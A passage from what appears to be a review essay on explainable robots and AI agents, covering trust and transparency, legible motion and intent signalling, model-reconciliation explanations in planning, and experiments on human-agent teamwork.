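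Winikoff suggests that the full explanations were too long or complex. The drone's full explanations may also have contained a mistake. In two scenarios, they gave the drone's task as guiding a first responder when it was delivering supplies. The contrastive explanations left this out. Anyone who noticed the apparent mistake had a good reason to trust the drone less, but the mistake cannot explain the result for the pancake robot.

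The experiment is too small to rule out a benefit from explanations. A simple comparison needs about 100 people per group, roughly three times as many as Winikoff had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, the size that Atf and Lewis's average implies. The evidence that full explanations do harm is also tentative, because neither of the two results on correctness would reach the usual 5% threshold after correcting for the six scenarios tested. The evidence for a difference between full and contrastive explanations is stronger, and it suggests that what an explanation leaves out can matter as much as whether one is given.

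### Why openness should sometimes lower trust

Kästner and colleagues give three reasons an explanation might fail to raise trust. The user may already trust the system completely, the explanation may reveal a problem, or the user may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to judge the system. An explanation that reveals a real problem should lower trust. If the household robot explains that it threw out the milk because it mistook the price for the date, its owner should trust it less to check the next carton.

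The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) distinguishes two uses of explanations: helping people recognize correct outputs and helping them recognize wrong ones. Studies that test only for an increase in trust miss the second use. If an explanation raises trust in good agents by one point and lowers trust in bad agents by one point, a study with equal numbers of each would find no average effect, even though both changes are desirable.

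A better experiment varies the quality of the agent and checks whether explanations help people tell good agents from bad ones. It should also record people's decisions, because trust ratings alone would have made the scout robot's helpful explanations look like a failure.

Inaccurate explanations can't reliably help people tell good agents from bad ones. But according to the review *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), researchers who expected explainability to "build trust" rarely discussed whether the explanations were accurate.

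### Trust when checking is impossible

O'Neill raises a more basic objection in her lectures, which concern British public institutions such as hospitals, schools and the police. She argues that people need trust because no guarantee is complete: "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." On this view, complete transparency would replace trust. An owner who reviews every decision her robot makes has much less need to trust it than one who leaves it alone all day.

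O'Neill also argues that openness can damage trust. Published audits and league tables became more common in the same years that reports of public distrust increased. People who know that everything they write will become public may write evasively, and large amounts of unsorted information can hide falsehoods. Families and friends trust each other without full disclosure. She concludes that deception is what undermines trust, and that reducing secrecy does not necessarily reduce deception.

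Her historical evidence is weak, because two trends can coincide without one causing the other. She also doubts that people really trust institutions less, since they still use them. The argument about guarantees is stronger, but it applies fully only to complete transparency, which no explanation facility provides. If a robot gives its owner a two-sentence answer about the milk, the owner must still trust it about everything else it did that afternoon.

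O'Neill thinks people place trust well when they can ask questions, trace a claim to its source and check it, so she does not favour blind trust either. She recalls that Socrates refused to write down his ideas because readers could not question a text. Her argument counts against an agent that displays everything it records, but supports one that answers follow-up questions with facts a person can verify. It also requires the agent's explanations to be faithful. O'Neill uses "deception" only for deliberate falsehood, and an unfaithful explanation from a language model need not be deliberate, but it still misleads a user who cannot check it.

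### Trust and usefulness in companion robots

Wortham and Theodorou also note that transparency may reduce the need for trust, and they ask what this would mean for robots whose usefulness depends on trust. A factory robot and its operator share a goal, so understanding the robot helps the operator achieve it. But a companion robot's value to an elderly patient may depend on her seeing it as a being with its own desires that chooses to spend time with her. If transparency leads her to see it as a machine following a program, she may lose some of the benefit.

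Wortham and Theodorou present this as a hypothesis and expect that designers can make robots both transparent and emotionally engaging. The R5 experiments give some support to their optimism, since seeing the decision diagram did not make the robot seem more mindless. But R5 is not a companion, and nobody in those experiments had formed a relationship with it.

Even if transparency made a companion robot less comforting, designers might be wrong to hide how it works. Under the British principles of robotics, which Wortham and Theodorou discuss, robots should not deceive vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent. A patient who is comforted only because she misunderstands the robot is the kind of user these principles are meant to protect.

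### Aiming for trustworthiness

Kästner and colleagues propose that designers should aim mainly for trustworthiness instead of trust. Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is mostly a property of the system. They define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if it meets two conditions:

- The system works properly in that context, which can include being fair as well as accurate.
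- If the person came to believe that it works properly, she would be justified in believing so.

Because of the second condition, the same system can be trustworthy to one person and not to another. A new cancer detector may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. People can also trust a system that isn't trustworthy, as when a judge trusts a racist risk-assessment program, or distrust one that is, as when a driver distrusts a navigation system that she knows is reliable.

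Kästner and colleagues give practical, moral and long-term reasons for putting trustworthiness first. The practical reason is that designers can control how well a system works much better than they can control users' attitudes. Consistent with this, Winikoff found that participants' existing trust in technology in general correlated with their trust in the pancake robot (rank correlation 0.52) and the drone (0.38). The moral reason is that a good system usually does less harm than a bad one, whether or not people trust it. In the long run, people can come to trust a system that works well as they use it, but a bad system will eventually disappoint those who trust it.

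In this account, explanations help meet the second condition by giving a person grounds for believing that the system works. This claim concerns what justifies a belief, so the small average effect on trust ratings does not refute it. But a person can have other grounds. Someone who has seen a system succeed in thousands of relevant tests may have good reason to rely on it without knowing how it works. Baron's *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025) argues that the kinds of trust appropriate for AI do not require explainability. Ning Fan argues instead that opaque systems are not proper objects of trust. Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025) finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

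A track record is less useful when conditions change, such as when a robot that reads printed dates is given a handwritten label. People can learn about such limits from explanations, so explanations can be useful even when a robot has a good record, and even if Baron is right that trust doesn't require them.

### The strongest case for linking transparency and trust

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, defend the link between explainability and trust. They treat trust as a willingness to rely on something with little or no monitoring. On this view, explainability fosters trust only if it justifies a belief that the system is trustworthy and this belief leads people to monitor it less.

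They argue that explanations generally fail this test when a doctor uses a diagnostic program. An explanation does not make the program more accurate, but it helps the doctor examine suspicious results. Examining results is a form of monitoring, so she is using the explanation to trust the program less. This conclusion depends partly on their definition of trust. Explanations could also show her which cases need checking and justify monitoring the rest less, much as the owner of the household robot might check only handwritten labels.

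The patient's position is different because she relies on the doctor and the program together. Suppose the program is right in 90 of 100 cases. Without explanations, the doctor rejects 2 of its 10 wrong answers and 2 of its 90 right ones, and so judges its advice correctly in 90 cases. With explanations, the doctor rejects 5 of the wrong answers and still only 2 of the right ones, and so judges correctly in 93. The patient now has more reason to trust the pair and less need for a second opinion, even though the program is no more accurate. Ferrario and Loi point out that the patient can trust the use of the program only if she trusts the doctor not to trust it completely.

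Cheon (2025) argues in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* that making algorithms explicable supports both warranted trust among the people affected by algorithmic decisions and the autonomy of the people who use algorithms to make decisions.

This defence avoids the main objections to the chain. It requires explanations to help the doctor catch errors without rejecting too much good advice. They don't have to make her more confident, and they can lower her trust in a bad program. The scout robot's explanations and the highlighted routes through large mazes helped people in this way, but the fuller display in the vehicle experiment did not help them reject more wrong recommendations. If the explanations the doctor sees are no better than that display at exposing errors, they give her patient no extra protection against the program's mistakes.

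## Intent communication: showing what a robot will do next

Intent communication means signalling a robot's goal or next action before or while it acts. Someone who meets a delivery robot in a narrow corridor mainly needs to know which side it will pass on. She has a second or two to find out, while a doctor can take a minute over a diagnostic program's reasons before accepting its advice.

Knowing a robot's reasons would rarely help a person get past it. The robot may keep left because its map shows an open door on the right, or because its software tends to keep it near walls, but either way the person should pass on the other side. The reasons become useful later, if the person complains that the robot blocked their way and an engineer has to change its settings. Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, a review of 77 papers, that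 close contact with robots leaves people little time to recognise and correct a misunderstanding.

What people need also depends on their role. In 47 of those papers the person is an observer, who supervises the robot and may have to take over, so it helps her to see the robot's planned path and what its sensors have detected. In 17 papers the person is a bystander, who is busy with something else and only wants to avoid a collision and feel safe. A bystander may not be looking at the robot, so the robot may have to get her attention with a sound before any other signal can work.

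Researchers count lights and gestures as explanations because they define an explanation by its effect on the observer. Wallkötter and colleagues define the explainability of robots and virtual characters as the ability to provide information about their inner workings through social cues, so that an observer can infer how or why they behave as they do. For example, a robot's glance towards a cup on its right can show an observer that its arm is swinging that way to reach the cup. A flashing turn signal fits the definition less well because it shows what the robot will do but not why.

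### How an observer infers a goal from movement

A robot can show what it will do next through its movement. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) proposed a mathematical model of how people guess a robot's goal by watching it move. The model assumes that people expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently. If an arm's path so far is a more efficient way to reach the left cup than the right one, an observer will think the arm is going for the left cup.

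To turn this into numbers, let C(g) be the cost of the observed motion if g were the goal. Cost might mean the length of the path, for example. The observer's belief in each goal is then proportional to exp(−C(g)/λ), where λ stands for inattention. To get a probability, divide by the sum over all the possible goals:

belief in g = exp(−C(g)/λ) ÷ sum of exp(−C(g′)/λ) over every possible goal g′

Suppose the arm is heading for the left cup, and its motion so far has a cost of 1 if the left cup is the goal and 2 if the right cup is. For an attentive observer with λ = 1, the two terms are exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−2) = 0.135, so her belief in the left cup is 0.368 ÷ 0.503, or 0.73. For a distracted observer with λ = 5, the terms are 0.819 and 0.670, and her belief in the left cup is 0.55. With two goals, the belief depends only on the difference between the costs divided by λ, so the robot would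 have to make the costs differ by 5 instead of 1 to bring the distracted observer up to 0.73.

The λ in this formula comes from a later study of robots in hallways, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. It is a modelling assumption, not a measurement of anyone's attention. The original version, in Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, has no λ. It uses the cost of the detour, which is the cost of the path so far plus the lowest cost of finishing from there, minus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the start. It also accounts for which goals the observer thought more likely before the robot moved.

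### Legible and predictable motion

Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the robot's goal from it, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. In a probabilistic model, legible motion maximises the probability of the goal given the motion, while predictable motion maximises the probability of the motion given the goal.

Predictable and legible motion often coincide, because when a robot has only one plausible goal, any sensible path reveals it. They differ when two possible goals are close together. An arm that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring cups moves as people expect, but for most of the reach they can't tell which cup it is going for. An arm that first swings wide, away from the other cup, takes a less efficient path but reveals its goal sooner. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting, which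 people make legible for others but aren't expected to write as carefully in a private diary.

Their legibility score averages the observer's belief in the true goal over the movement, giving more weight to the early part, when the information is most useful. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Stage of the reach | Weight | Belief in true goal, straight path | Belief in true goal, curved path |
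|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Late | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Weighted average | | 0.60 | 0.79 |

To plan a legible movement, the software starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise this score. These adjustments bend the path away from the other object, even though the robot isn't explicitly programmed to exaggerate. If three objects stand in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, the straight path is also the most legible, because a bend either way would suggest one of the neighbours.

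In some layouts, the formula's score keeps rising however far the path bends, but real people eventually stop comparing the two goals and start to wonder whether something is wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this with 297 people who watched a dot move towards one of two targets and stopped the video when they thought they knew which. Moderate exaggeration helped a great deal, but allowing inefficiency beyond a certain limit brought no further benefit. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. Those who saw a path allowed eight times that limit were less confident and more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither target. The researchers therefore limited how inefficient a legible path may be.

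Observers also disagree about what counts as efficient, which is a harder problem. In an earlier experiment, the same team showed people videos of a dot, a person and a two-armed robot called HERB. People identified the goal sooner from the legible videos, but the effect was small, with an average score of 6.75 against 5.73 for the predictable ones. HERB's straight reach matched people's expectations no better than its curved one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, all five gave different reasons for the path they imagined. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought it would grasp the object from above. A single cost function may therefore not fit every observer.

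A robot can also make its goal clear but still move unpredictably. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) gives jitter and abrupt changes of plan as examples. It recommends that a robot move more predictably as uncertainty grows, and give way or ask for clarification when movement alone cannot resolve it.

Engineers have since turned to machine learning to generate legible motion. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), some train robots by rewarding legibility, and others train a model of the observer to predict which goal people will infer. One recent system, Legibility Diffuser, does not account for how ambiguous the surroundings are, and someone has to set by hand how strongly it exaggerates the robot's motion.

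### Working beside a legible robot

Unlike the video experiments, *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) studied people working alongside a robot. Eighteen participants each filled tea orders with the robot. It fetched one of four coloured cups while the participant gathered the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. The sooner participants knew which cup the robot was reaching for, the sooner they could start gathering.

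When two cups stood close together, legible motion cut the time people took to work out the robot's goal by 33% compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. But the total time for the order did not fall significantly, because some people who had guessed correctly hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure. Perhaps they would stop checking after a week of working with the robot, but the experiment was too short to show that.

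Participants also rated the legible motion as at least as predictable as the straight reach, contrary to the theory. The researchers suggest that people came to believe they had expected whichever motion was easier to work with. In a small online follow-up, where people did not have to guess the goal, about 70% chose the straight reach as closer to what they expected. Asking people is therefore a poor way to measure how predictable a robot's motion is, at least after they have worked with the robot.

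A third kind of motion in the experiment came from a standard route-finding program that only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. The motion twisted about, and the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible paths. Some participants thought the robot was searching for a cup, and one wrote that it had tricked her, though the program was not designed to do either. These participants made up explanations when the robot did not supply one, but their false explanations did not lead to any harm.

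### Which intention to signal in a hallway

Goyal and colleagues tested whether a robot should signal which side it will pass on instead of where it is going. Most research on legible motion focuses on the destination, but two people who meet in a hallway seldom care where the other is going. They need to agree on which side to pass.

They built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long inside a laboratory. Each of 45 participants walked back and forth, putting coloured stickers on an easel at each end, while a slim wheeled robot travelled the other way and met them head-on. Everyone did this with five versions of the robot's software:

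- One signalled its destination, the far end of the hallway.
- One signalled a passing side that the software had picked at random and kept throughout the encounter.
- One predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other.
- One, called Social Momentum, moved so as to reinforce whichever passing side was already emerging.
- One avoided collisions without signalling anything.

The robot signalled what it would do next only by how it moved, without lights or voice. The researchers asked people to rate how competent the robot seemed on a scale of 1 to 9. They also calculated how much of the avoidance the robot contributed, and how long before their closest approach the robot and the person were on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart.

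| What the robot signalled | Competence rating | Seconds of safe course before passing | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging side (Social Momentum) | 5.75 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Side opposite the person's | 5.66 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Fixed random side | 5.05 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 | 9% |

Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing, and the robot did less of the avoiding. The most efficient path to the far end of a hallway is also the one that best reveals the far end as the goal, so the robot drove down the middle. Participants complained that it ignored where they were and took the path they were on. People changed speed abruptly less often with each of the three versions that signalled a side than with the destination version.

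People's opinions of the robot improved only when it adapted to them. They rated the two adaptive versions as more competent than the other three, but gave the version that kept to a randomly chosen side the same average rating as the one with no signal. A robot can make its intention clear and still be a nuisance, for example by keeping to the left when someone has already started that way.

This makes it hard to say how much of the benefit came from communication. An adaptive robot both reveals its plan and gets out of the way, and people may like it only because it gets out of the way. The seconds of safe course measure has a similar weakness, since a robot that veers aside early creates clearance even if the person never notices. Participants reported no significant difference between versions in how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, although that question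 may have made them think of its destination.

The best evidence that an early signal itself helps comes from the version of the robot that signalled a fixed, randomly chosen side. In about 69% of all encounters, the pair passed on the same customary side, but the random version followed that custom only about half the time. The pair still agreed on a safe course earlier than with the robot that signalled nothing, so following the custom cannot explain the whole effect.

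### Signalling to distracted people

The belief model implies that distraction should weaken a signal, since a larger λ moves every belief closer to a guess. In their second study, Goyal and colleagues had another 45 people do the sticker task while listening to a passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. The robot used one of the two adaptive versions or no signal. People reported about twice as much mental demand as the undistracted group and walked more slowly.

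The robot's signals still improved people's movement when they were distracted. Distracted people were on a safe course 2.35 seconds before passing with Social Momentum and 1.78 seconds with the other adaptive version, compared with 0.81 seconds without a signal. They also walked significantly more smoothly with Social Momentum than with no signal, but their ratings of the three versions did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that distracted pedestrians respond to movement at the edge of their attention without consciously working out what the robot intends. A simpler possibility is that the robot gave them more room, which would help whether or not they were paying attention.

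The movement data suggest that legible motion has some value for people on their phones, at least with a slow robot (it never exceeded 0.33 metres per second) and one person at a time in a laboratory hallway. A company that tested such a robot only with questionnaires might conclude that it had none.

### Lights, projections, text and speech

Designers add other signals to robots because movement alone cannot convey everything. A stationary robot cannot use its path to show that it is about to reverse, and the curve of an arm's motion cannot show that a sensor has failed. Pascher and colleagues found examples of other signals, including a display reading "stop" or "moving", a robot that gently bumps a deaf person to announce an event, and one that asks a passer-by to press a lift button.

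Projection puts information where people need it, whereas with text or a symbol on a screen, they have to work out which part of the room it refers to. An experimental robotic forklift projected its planned path onto the floor, and people felt safer around it. According to Pascher and colleagues, they could choose safer walking routes and come closer without triggering the robot's safety shutdown. But projection depends on the lighting, and people or objects can block it (*Mirror Skin*, 2025). Augmented reality can also show arrows and paths in place, but only to people who have the equipment.

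Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared several signals on the four-legged robot Spot. They showed 210 people short videos of it starting to move, turning, passing someone or meeting a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, viewers predicted its next action by choosing from five options or "other". The body signals included leaning into a turn, and crouching or bowing to give way.

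| Signal | Next action predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

Without a signal, people were about as accurate as chance. Body movement tripled their accuracy but slightly lowered their confidence, from about 4.7 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. People who saw no signal were evidently far too confident.

Text and speech had an advantage because phrases such as "turning left" almost repeated the answer on the questionnaire. The researchers also enlarged the robot's display in the videos to make it easy to see. On a noisy street, or for someone who is behind the robot or cannot read the language, leaning might work better than it did in the videos. Pascher and colleagues describe one test in which people followed a robot guide for those with hearing loss more successfully when it beckoned with its head than when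 it flashed a strip of lights.

In the Spot videos, combining signals that agreed did not raise accuracy above that of the best single signals. Nine in ten viewers already answered correctly with text alone, so there was little room for a second signal to help. In an earlier experiment with a humanoid robot that picked objects from shared bins, however, displaying the next bin's number and using informative movement worked better together than either did alone.

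### From video to a museum floor

Online videos are cheap and show everyone the same clip from a good angle, but people encounter robots in less convenient conditions. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same test online and at the Deutsches Museum in Munich. They recruited 100 people for the online survey, 97 of whom they included in the analysis, and 139 visitors at the museum.

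The robot was a wheeled platform with a strip of lights. For half the trials it also carried the humanoid Nao, which spoke and gestured on its behalf. Each person saw five messages in both forms and chose a meaning from a list. One message was that the robot was idle, which the platform signalled with a green light and Nao by sitting down. The results for the other four were:

| Message | Lights | Speech and gesture | Understood, lights | Understood, speech and gesture |
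|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants attention | White pulse | Waves and asks for assistance | 39% | 85% |
| About to turn | Yellow sweep | Looks, points and says "Turning left" | 33% | 77% |
| Has an error | Red pulse | Shakes head, crosses arms and reports an error | 77% | 91% |
| Path blocked | Red pulse | Points at the obstacle and asks someone to clear it | 77% | 54% |

Red lights did fairly well because people already associate red with faults, whereas white and yellow lights have no such fixed meaning on a robot. The scoring for turns was lenient for both methods, since people only had to recognise that the robot would turn, not which way.

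Speech's poor result in the last row probably reflects the questionnaire. The choices did not include a blocked path, and the researchers compared how many people chose "an error occurred". Someone who heard the robot ask for help could sensibly have chosen "tried to get attention" instead. The robot also used the same red light for an internal error, so the light could not show that the obstacle was the problem. When Nao pointed without speaking, only 28% chose the error answer.

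Across all messages, the average share of correct answers fell from 65% online to 35% in the museum. The drop was larger for lights. Schreiter and colleagues attribute this to noise, distractions and awkward viewing angles. They recommend using simple lights to show a robot's status and combining speech and gesture to communicate its intentions.

The drop may be only partly due to the robot's physical presence. Online viewers could replay a clip, whereas museum visitors watched once, in groups of 5 to 30, and the two samples were different people. The R5 robot's decision diagram helped observers about as much in person as on video, but they had several minutes to study it. A brief signal from a moving machine is easier to miss. If Spot's lights and text lost as much of their effect on a real street as Schreiter's signals did in the museum, Cohen's percentages would be far too optimistic.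 Cohen and colleagues warn that videos may make such signals seem more effective than they are.

### Displays for pedestrians on automated vehicles

A pedestrian can often tell from a driver's wave or glance that it is safe to cross. An automated vehicle may have nobody in the driving seat, so developers have proposed external human-machine interfaces, such as lights, symbols or text on the bodywork, to show whether the vehicle will give way.

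The two 2026 robot experiments are relevant to these displays, although neither used a car. Schreiter and colleagues modelled their yellow sweep on vehicle indicators, but only a third of people recognised it as a turn. They suggest that everyone has learned what the signal means in traffic, but that it is less clear elsewhere. A new light pattern on a car would also be unclear, because pedestrians have not yet learned that, say, a pulsing strip means the car is yielding. Text avoids this problem for people who can read it. The text in the Spot videos included "pedestrian crossing" and "robot crossing", which make clear who will go first.

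The hallway studies suggest that a car's display should show a pedestrian whether the car will stop for her, since she has little use for its destination. The car can begin to show this by braking early. In the belief model, early braking is good evidence that the car will stop, because it has little downside for a car that plans to stop and a considerable one for a car that plans to drive on. A screen can show the same message equally easily in both cases, so the message is worth believing only if the software that controls the brakes also controls the screen, and only while the car keeps to its plan.

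How people react when the two disagree is therefore important. In some of the videos Cohen and colleagues used, Spot's signals conflicted. For example, text announced a right turn while its body turned left. Viewers were less confident than when the signals agreed, but no less confident than when they saw no signal, and their trust in the robot fell only slightly. A pedestrian who reacted the same way to a car that displayed "pedestrian crossing" without slowing down could step in front of it.

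## Collaboration: agreeing on a plan with a human partner

Someone who shares a job with a robot has to fit her work around the robot's until the job is finished, so she needs more information than a pedestrian, who needs to know only whether a car will stop.

In 2004, Gary Klein and colleagues set out ten challenges in making automation a "team player". Matthew Johnson and colleagues later developed coactive design, a method that starts from how team members depend on one another. It requires an agent to be observable, predictable and directable. Suppose a woman and her robot cook dinner together. The robot is observable if she can tell that it is waiting for the oven. It is predictable if she can start the sauce knowing that the robot will drain the pasta when the timer rings, and directable if she can tell it to leave the pasta alone. The robot can also direct her, for example by asking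 her to step back from the oven door.

Johnson's team used the method for a simulated robot in a competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The robot could not recognise the hose, so its operator identified the hose for it. The robot then positioned the hose while the operator guided its arm to the tap.

A team can suffer when a robot is capable but hard to observe. Stubbs, Wettergreen and Hinds spent more than 800 hours watching scientists use a remote robot to look for microorganisms in Chile's Atacama Desert. As the robot gained autonomy, the team became less effective, mostly because the scientists spent time discussing why the robot had made its decisions.

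### Correcting the person's model of the task

Older planning programs explained a plan by showing that it was correct according to the program's own model of the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this a soliloquy. Such an explanation may satisfy an expert who knows the program well, but other people often have a different model of the task, in which the plan looks wasteful or impossible. Chakraborti and colleagues propose model reconciliation, in which the agent finds and corrects the differences that matter.

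A model here consists of the starting facts, the goal and the available actions, with each action's conditions, effects and cost. The best plan is the one that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. A robot has to explain itself when its plan is best in its own model but not in the person's.

Suppose a robot has to photograph a room in a damaged building. Its supervisor is outside with a map from before the disaster, and the only change she knows about is the rubble in the side corridor. The figures below are invented.

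| Route | Cost in the supervisor's model | Cost in the robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 6 | Impassable |
| Side corridor, clearing rubble on the way | 14 | 14 |
| Through two collapsed walls | Impassable | 9 |

The robot plans to go through the collapsed walls, while the supervisor expects it to use the main corridor. Their models differ on four facts: debris has blocked the main corridor, the first wall has fallen, the second wall has fallen, and a storeroom door elsewhere has jammed. The software looks for the smallest explanation as follows:

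1. It tries each correction alone. If the supervisor learns only that the main corridor is impassable, she will expect the robot to use the side corridor. None of the other three facts changes the route she expects.
2. It tries pairs. If she learns that both walls have fallen, she will see that the robot's route is possible, but the main corridor will still look cheaper. No other pair works either.
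3. It tries sets of three. Once she knows about the main corridor and both walls, the robot's route is the cheapest in her model. The search stops, and the robot doesn't mention the storeroom.

The second step shows why the explanation has to show that the plan is the best one, not just a possible one. A supervisor who knew only about the walls would still ask why the robot had not taken the main corridor.

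In symbols, let M be the person's model and E a set of corrections, each of them true in the robot's model. The explanation is the smallest E for which:

cost of the robot's plan in M + E = lowest cost of any plan in M + E

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on standard planning problems. No people took part. The researchers simulated the person's model by randomly deleting conditions and effects from the robot's. In problems about stacking blocks and operating a Mars rover, the models differed in ten ways, and the smallest explanations needed one to three corrections. In a logistics problem with five differences, the smallest explanations needed four or five.

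The search can be slow because the software may have to solve a new planning problem for each set of corrections, and ten differences allow 1,024 sets. On one of the block problems, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

The smallest explanation may also stop working when the person learns something else. The Fetch robot must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm automatically lowers the torso. If a user knows none of this, the robot can justify tucking its arm by saying that it must do so before moving. But if she later learns that the torso must also be down, she will expect a separate step to lower it, and the plan will look wrong again. The researchers therefore define a second, often longer kind of explanation that remains sufficient whatever other true facts the person learns. For Fetch,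 this explanation is that the torso must be down and that tucking the arm lowers it.

### Doing what the person expects

The robot could instead choose an explicable plan, one that the person already expects. Such a plan can be inefficient, and in the damaged building it is impossible because the supervisor expects the robot to use a corridor that it cannot enter. As a compromise, the robot can tell her only that the main corridor is impassable and then take the side corridor. This requires just one correction, but the route has a cost of 14 instead of 9.

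Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the robot weigh these options while it plans. It picks the plan and explanation with the lowest total of:

number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's best plan)

The designer sets α, which determines how many corrections are worth making to save one unit of cost. The route through the walls scores 3 + α × 0 = 3, and the side corridor scores 1 + α × 5. The scores are equal when α is 0.4. Below that value, the robot takes the side corridor. Above it, the robot takes the lower-cost route through the walls and gives the longer explanation. A low α suits a robot with a poor radio link, while one running out of battery needs a higher value.

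The compromise leaves the supervisor wrongly believing that the robot took the best route available. Everything the robot told her is true, but she still does not know about the fallen walls, which could matter if she then sends a rescue team into the building.

The researchers also tested these options with 27 people, who acted as the supervisor in a mock rescue. Each person saw 12 maps with a planned route and judged whether the route was the best one. Participants could ask for an explanation but lost a few points for doing so.

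| Plan | Average corrections needed | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan the person expected | 0 | 16 |

The averages come from different numbers of maps, so they show only the general pattern. The compromise shortened the explanation, but people asked for one about as often as they did for the robot's best plan, since both plans looked suboptimal on their maps. They asked less often about the plans they should have expected, though still about a third of the time.

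### Finding out what the person believes

That last result casts doubt on the method's assumption that people can work out the best plan in their own model as well as the software can. A supervisor may have an accurate map and still misjudge which route is shortest. Her map then needs no correction, and it would help more to show her the length of each route.

The method also assumes that the robot knows the person's model. This is fairly easy for the robot in the rescue example, which has a copy of the supervisor's old map. A household robot has no such record of what its owner thinks it can do, so it has to infer her beliefs from what she says and does. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of how people and robots attribute mental states to each other. In several, people rated robots that reasoned about human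 beliefs as more helpful or trustworthy. None of the eight checked whether what the robot conveyed matched its actual reasoning.

Even when the robot knows the person's model, several explanations may be equally short. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory, so the number of corrections is only a rough measure of an explanation's quality.

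*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead lets the person test alternatives. If the supervisor asks why the robot is not using the side corridor, the software adds that route as a constraint, makes a new plan and compares the costs of the two plans, 14 and 9. The robot does not need to estimate what she believes, but she has to think of the right question.

Model reconciliation as described here changes only the person's model. The supervisor may know something the robot does not, for example that the floor beyond the fallen walls is unsafe. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person could respond to an explanation by correcting the robot, but their algorithms do not cover this. They also treat the person as an observer of the robot's plan who has no tasks of her own to coordinate with it.

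### Whether explanations make teams faster

Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, tested explanations in a computer game. A person and a software agent work together to search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver six of them in a set order as fast as they can. Each can carry only one block at a time. Neither can see the other, so they send messages to avoid wasting time by searching the same room or fetching the same block.

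Sixteen people played one session with an agent that explained its actions and one with an agent that did not. Both agents announced what they saw and did, with messages such as "I'm going to Room C1". The explaining agent also stated its goal, such as looking for an orange block.

| Measure | With explanations | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 596 seconds | 593 seconds | 0.95 |
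| "I had a good idea of what the agent was doing" (1–7) | 6.1 | 5.1 | 0.030 |
| "I understood the reasons behind the agent's behavior" (1–7) | 5.9 | 5.7 | 0.65 |

The first row is a measure of performance, and the other two are measures of opinion. People felt better informed about what the agent was doing, but their teams were no faster. With only 16 people, and finishing times that typically differed by around 100 seconds, the experiment could easily have missed a one-minute saving.

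Harbers and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. People may have spent as much time reading the explanations as they saved by coordinating better. Some lost time by confusing similar colours, and many assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate. The task may also have been so simple that players could guess the agent's reasons from its actions. For example, if the team needs an orange block and the agent heads for an unsearched room, its goal is fairly obvious.

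Other researchers later made the game harder by adding heavy blocks. A player carrying one could not leave the room unless a teammate held the door, so finishing required two players to act together. In this version, sharing goals did improve the performance of teams that included people. Teams did better when the agents shared only their goals, such as which block they were about to deliver, than when they also reported what they knew about the rooms, which the researchers attribute to information overload.

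The two experiments are compatible if explanations help only when a player would not otherwise know what her partner needs. The messages in the second game also conveyed intent more than reasons, since they told teammates what an agent would do next. Neither experiment shows that a team works faster when its members know why an agent chose its goal.

### Visual and spoken feedback in shared control

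Partners can also share control of a single machine. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied a robot arm that 25 people steered with joysticks. The robot guessed which object the person wanted and helped to move the arm towards it. Its movement was a weighted average:

movement = (1 − w) × person's input + w × robot's input

The weight w rises as the robot becomes more confident in its guess about what the person wants. If she wants the cup but the robot has guessed the bottle, she has to struggle against its help, and without feedback she may not know why.

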